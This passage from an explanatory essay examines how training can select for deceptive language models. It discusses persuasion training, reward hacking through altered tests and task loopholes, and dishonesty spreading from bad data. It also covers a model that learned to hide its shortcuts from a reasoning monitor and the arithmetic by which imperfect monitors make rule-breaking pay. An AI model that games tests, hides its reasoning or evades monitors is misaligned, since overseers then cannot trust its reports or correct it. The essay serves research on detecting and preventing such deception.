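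Capability training can also strengthen abilities that a scheming model would need. A commenter on *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes an earlier analysis which found that, during part of the capabilities training of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training, the model increasingly wrote about how its work would be graded. A model needs this kind of situational awareness to deceive a grader, though thinking about the grader is not itself deception.

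Selecting for persuasion makes deception more likely. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of them preferred. The table shows how often the trained model beat the original model, and how often GPT-4o judged that a message misrepresented the product or spread disinformation.

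| Task and model | Wins against the original, above 50% | Misleading messages, before | Misleading messages, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.1 points | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Sales, Llama | +6.3 points | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | +2.4 points | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.2 points | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | +5.4 points | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.8 points | 7.78% | 6.64% |

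Also training the models to predict what the audience thought raised Qwen's disinformation on social media further, to 4.79%. El and Zou describe this as a 188.6% increase, which is correct but sounds more dramatic than a rise of three percentage points. They conclude that competition for an audience pushes models toward deception, even when they are instructed to be truthful.

The sales results do not fit that explanation well. If false claims had won customers, they should have increased most where sales did. Instead, Llama won many more customers while misrepresenting products hardly more often (about 25 of 1,024 pitches, up from 23), and Qwen misrepresented products more often but won almost no additional customers. One trained model invented the detail that a watch case was made of silicone. It may have learned to write more specific pitches and made up details to fill them. Checking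 whether the invented details usually flattered the product would help distinguish deception from hallucination.

El and Zou's simulated customers also never received the product, so they could not learn to distrust the seller. In McNally and Jackson's model of animal cooperation, deceivers stop spreading once others get better at spotting them. A company that trained its sales model on returns and complaints as well as purchases might find that it misrepresents products less.

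### Exploiting flawed tasks

A model can also earn rewards by exploiting a flaw in a task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding model might alter the tests its program has to pass. *Emergent Deceptive Behaviors in Reward-Optimizing LLMs* describes five tasks, each with a loophole such as a faulty measure of success or a chance for the model to grade itself. The models learned to exploit the loopholes and could use the same strategies on new tasks. Other models learned the strategies just from training on data the first models produced.

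How quickly this happens varies a lot. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that models learned to exploit flawed coding tasks very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers prompted them to look for exploits. A reward can only reinforce what a model tries, so a model that never finds the loophole will not learn to use it. More capable models may find more loopholes, in which case selecting for capability would also speed up reward hacking.

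Clear instructions can stop a model from cheating even if it regularly cheats without them. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested seven models on coding tasks in which a test contradicted the written specification. Five of the models cheated to pass the test, in 88% of their runs overall. With one added sentence stating whether the test or the specification took priority, none of the models cheated in 280 runs, and in 279 of them the model left the test failing and reported the conflict. The five models evidently treated passing the test as their default goal, but they could still do the task honestly.

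### Whether dishonesty spreads

In He and colleagues' experiment, rewarding deception in games did not make the model deceive more often in other conversations. Training on bad advice, however, has made models more deceptive outside the training task. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that models trained on medical answers with severe errors had a deception rate of 34.46 on a general test of deception under pressure, compared with 22.16 for models trained on normal medical answers. Training on faulty code or incorrect mathematics had similar effects.

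Small amounts of bad training data may be enough to make a model less honest. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) cites a finding that honest behaviour fell by more than 20% when 1% of the training samples were bad. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), reducing the share of flawed samples makes the dishonesty less severe but does not eliminate it. The same report found that models can also become more deceptive through interaction with biased users, without deliberately harmful training data.

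Training a model on wrong medical answers surprisingly does more harm than having it practice lying in Werewolf. One explanation, which *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* mentions, is that a language model maintains something like a character, and that narrow training can change the whole character. A model trained to give patients dangerous advice may become the kind of character that would do so, and such a character would probably lie too. But even an honest person lies in Werewolf when the rules call for it, so training on the game need not change the character. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of training on the same model with the same tests.

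Learning to reward hack seems to lead to other misbehaviour less predictably. In one earlier experiment, misbehaviour increased on every test once a model had learned to hack. In a follow-up, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the models regularly learned to hack, but this led to severe misbehaviour on only some of the tests. When the researchers added a penalty to keep the model close to its original behaviour, it still learned to hack, but its written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem, so a developer who read only the reasoning would have missed the cheating.

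### Filters that miss the best deceivers

Suppose a developer has 100 models, of which 80 are honest, 15 are clumsy deceivers and 5 are skilled deceivers. Its test catches 90% of the clumsy deceivers and 20% of the skilled ones, and never flags an honest model. If the developer discards every model the test flags, it removes an average of 13.5 clumsy deceivers and one skilled one. Deceivers fall from 20% of the models to about 6%, but the proportion of deceivers who are skilled rises from 25% to about 73%.

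A developer may prefer to retrain the models it catches, since training new ones is expensive. Suppose retraining makes the skilled deceiver and two-thirds of the clumsy ones honest but teaches the remaining third to hide their deception better. The developer then has a larger number of skilled deceivers than it had at the start.

| | Honest | Clumsy deceivers | Skilled deceivers | Deceivers among all models | Skilled among deceivers |
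|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 80 | 15 | 5 | 20% | 25% |
| After discarding those caught | 80 | 1.5 | 4 | 6% | 73% |
| After retraining those caught | 90 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 10% | 85% |

Discarding deceivers is still worthwhile because every kind of deceiver becomes rarer, but harm falls by less than the number of deceivers. The share of deceivers falls by more than two-thirds, but if a skilled deceiver does ten times as much harm as a clumsy one, the average harm per model falls by only about a quarter.

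The 2025 survey *AI Deception* is more pessimistic. It describes an arms race in which attempts to reduce deception select for more covert forms of it. This happens in the last row of the table, but only because of the assumption that a third of the clumsy deceivers learn to hide. If all of them had become honest, retraining would have left just 4 skilled deceivers, as many as discarding did. It is unclear whether OpenAI's training against scheming made models more honest or better at hiding, because its results depend on trusting the models' written reasoning.

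While training a model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to what the model wrote in its reasoning, as Dragan and Popa report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the training run, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that are typical of hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

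If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The ones the model didn't mention then rose from about 11 to 46, while the ones it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the problem got worse.

In a similar run in which the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model continued to mention shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is probably why it stopped mentioning them in the other run. That run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model. The model may not have intended to hide anything. Mentioning a shortcut reduced its reward, so it learned not to mention them, as Courtland's dog learned to limp. Whether or not it intended to hide them, its cheating became harder to catch by reading its reasoning. Google's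 policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) explains why a model can earn more reward from this kind of behaviour when the monitor is imperfect. Suppose a model gets 10 points for completing a task. It succeeds half the time if it obeys the safety rules and 90% of the time if it breaks them, so breaking them earns 4 more points on average. If the monitor deducts 10 points for each violation it detects, breaking the rules still earns more points on average as long as the monitor detects fewer than 40% of violations.

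At a detection rate of 50%, training favours obedience. But if the model gets better at evading the monitor and the rate drops to 30%, training starts to favour breaking the rules, even though the rules and the penalty haven't changed. Doubling the penalty would lower the threshold to 20%, but that helps only until the model gets better at evasion again. Baum concludes that more training can make a model less safe, and that improving the monitor leads to a contest in which even one loss for developers may be unacceptable.

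Separate training in good behaviour may not solve this. Baum points out that if a model can tell this training apart from ordinary tasks, it may learn to follow the rules only during the training. However, the argument assumes that breaking the rules helps with the task and that the model tries it during training. Developers can weaken the incentive by designing tasks that a model can complete within the rules and by ensuring that breaking them earns no reward.

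### The case for building skilled deceivers

The developer in the example knew how many skilled deceivers its test missed. A real developer can find this out only by trying the test on skilled deceivers. If it has only clumsy ones, it will conclude that the test catches 90% of deceivers, even though the test catches only 20% of the most dangerous ones. Researchers therefore have good reason to build some models that deceive well, and to keep them away from users.

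The Avalon conversations that Saad and colleagues used to train their detector are a small-scale example, because each evil player has one of three skill levels. Low-skilled players contradict themselves or give themselves away in other obvious ways, while highly skilled ones plan ahead and mislead subtly. The researchers did not train a version on low-skilled players alone, so it is unclear how much the highly skilled ones contributed to the detector's success.

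Models can learn exploits from data that another model produced, so developers also have to keep the output of models built to deceive out of later training data. This is easy to overlook when researchers publish transcripts from these models for others to study.

Deceptive skill is useful in honest work too. An assistant helping a novelist has to write a convincing liar, and a negotiator has to notice when the other side is bluffing. If a developer selected against the ability to deceive, the formula for correlated selection implies that abilities positively correlated with it would also decline. For example, if skill at deceiving had a correlation of 0.6 with social understanding, keeping the worst deceiver of ten models would reduce social understanding by 0.92 standard deviations on average.

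Selecting against the willingness to deceive should reduce capability much less than selecting against the ability. Panfilov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 between capability and choosing to lie. At that correlation, keeping the least willing of ten models would reduce capability by about 0.32 standard deviations. The survey's claim that nobody can remove deception without damaging a model's intelligence is therefore more plausible for the ability than for the willingness. Even the ability may be partly separable from intelligence, since Zhang and colleagues trained models to read other players better without rewarding them for deceiving anyone.

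### Keeping a test from becoming a training target

Any test that influences training can lose its value, even if nobody trains on its questions. Suppose a developer makes ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best score on an honesty test. If the test has a correlation of 0.6 with real honesty, the winner's score will be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on average, but its honesty will be 0.92 above. The difference of 0.62 comes from luck and from whatever else raises the score, such as sounding honest. This difference grows as the developer tries more versions.

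A private test set, which the developer never uses for training or for choosing between versions, can reveal the problem. When He and colleagues continued training the 4B model past its best point, its win rate on the training games rose from 81.1% to 85.6%, so someone who looked only at those games would have thought it was still improving. But its win rate on the other games fell from 54.4% to 44.7%. In Resistance, one of those other games, the hidden players went from 52 wins out of 60 to 27.

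But He and colleagues also used the other games to choose which version of the model to report, so those games were not a fully independent test. They acknowledge this and suggest choosing the version with a separate set of games. In a repeat of the same training, the model won only 38.1% of the other games at the same point, so the 54.4% was probably partly luck.

Several other measures follow from the same reasoning:

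- An outside organisation can hold the private test and limit how often a developer may use it. Each attempt tells the developer something about the test, even if it sees only a score.
- Developers can keep some detectors out of training altogether. If they penalise a model whenever a probe of its internal activations indicates dishonesty, the model may learn to avoid the probe instead of learning to be honest.
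- Testers can change the opponents, the rules and the story. The model that learned to deceive Gemma would have looked like a skilled deceiver if He and colleagues had not tried a second opponent.
- When a model fails, the developer can look for the cause in its training, such as a flawed task or bad data, and fix that. Retraining the model until it passes risks producing the skilled deceivers that the test cannot catch.

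A model can recognise a private test by its general style, even if it has never seen the questions. Developers can compare the model's private test results with its behaviour in real use, where users have not designed the situation to test it.
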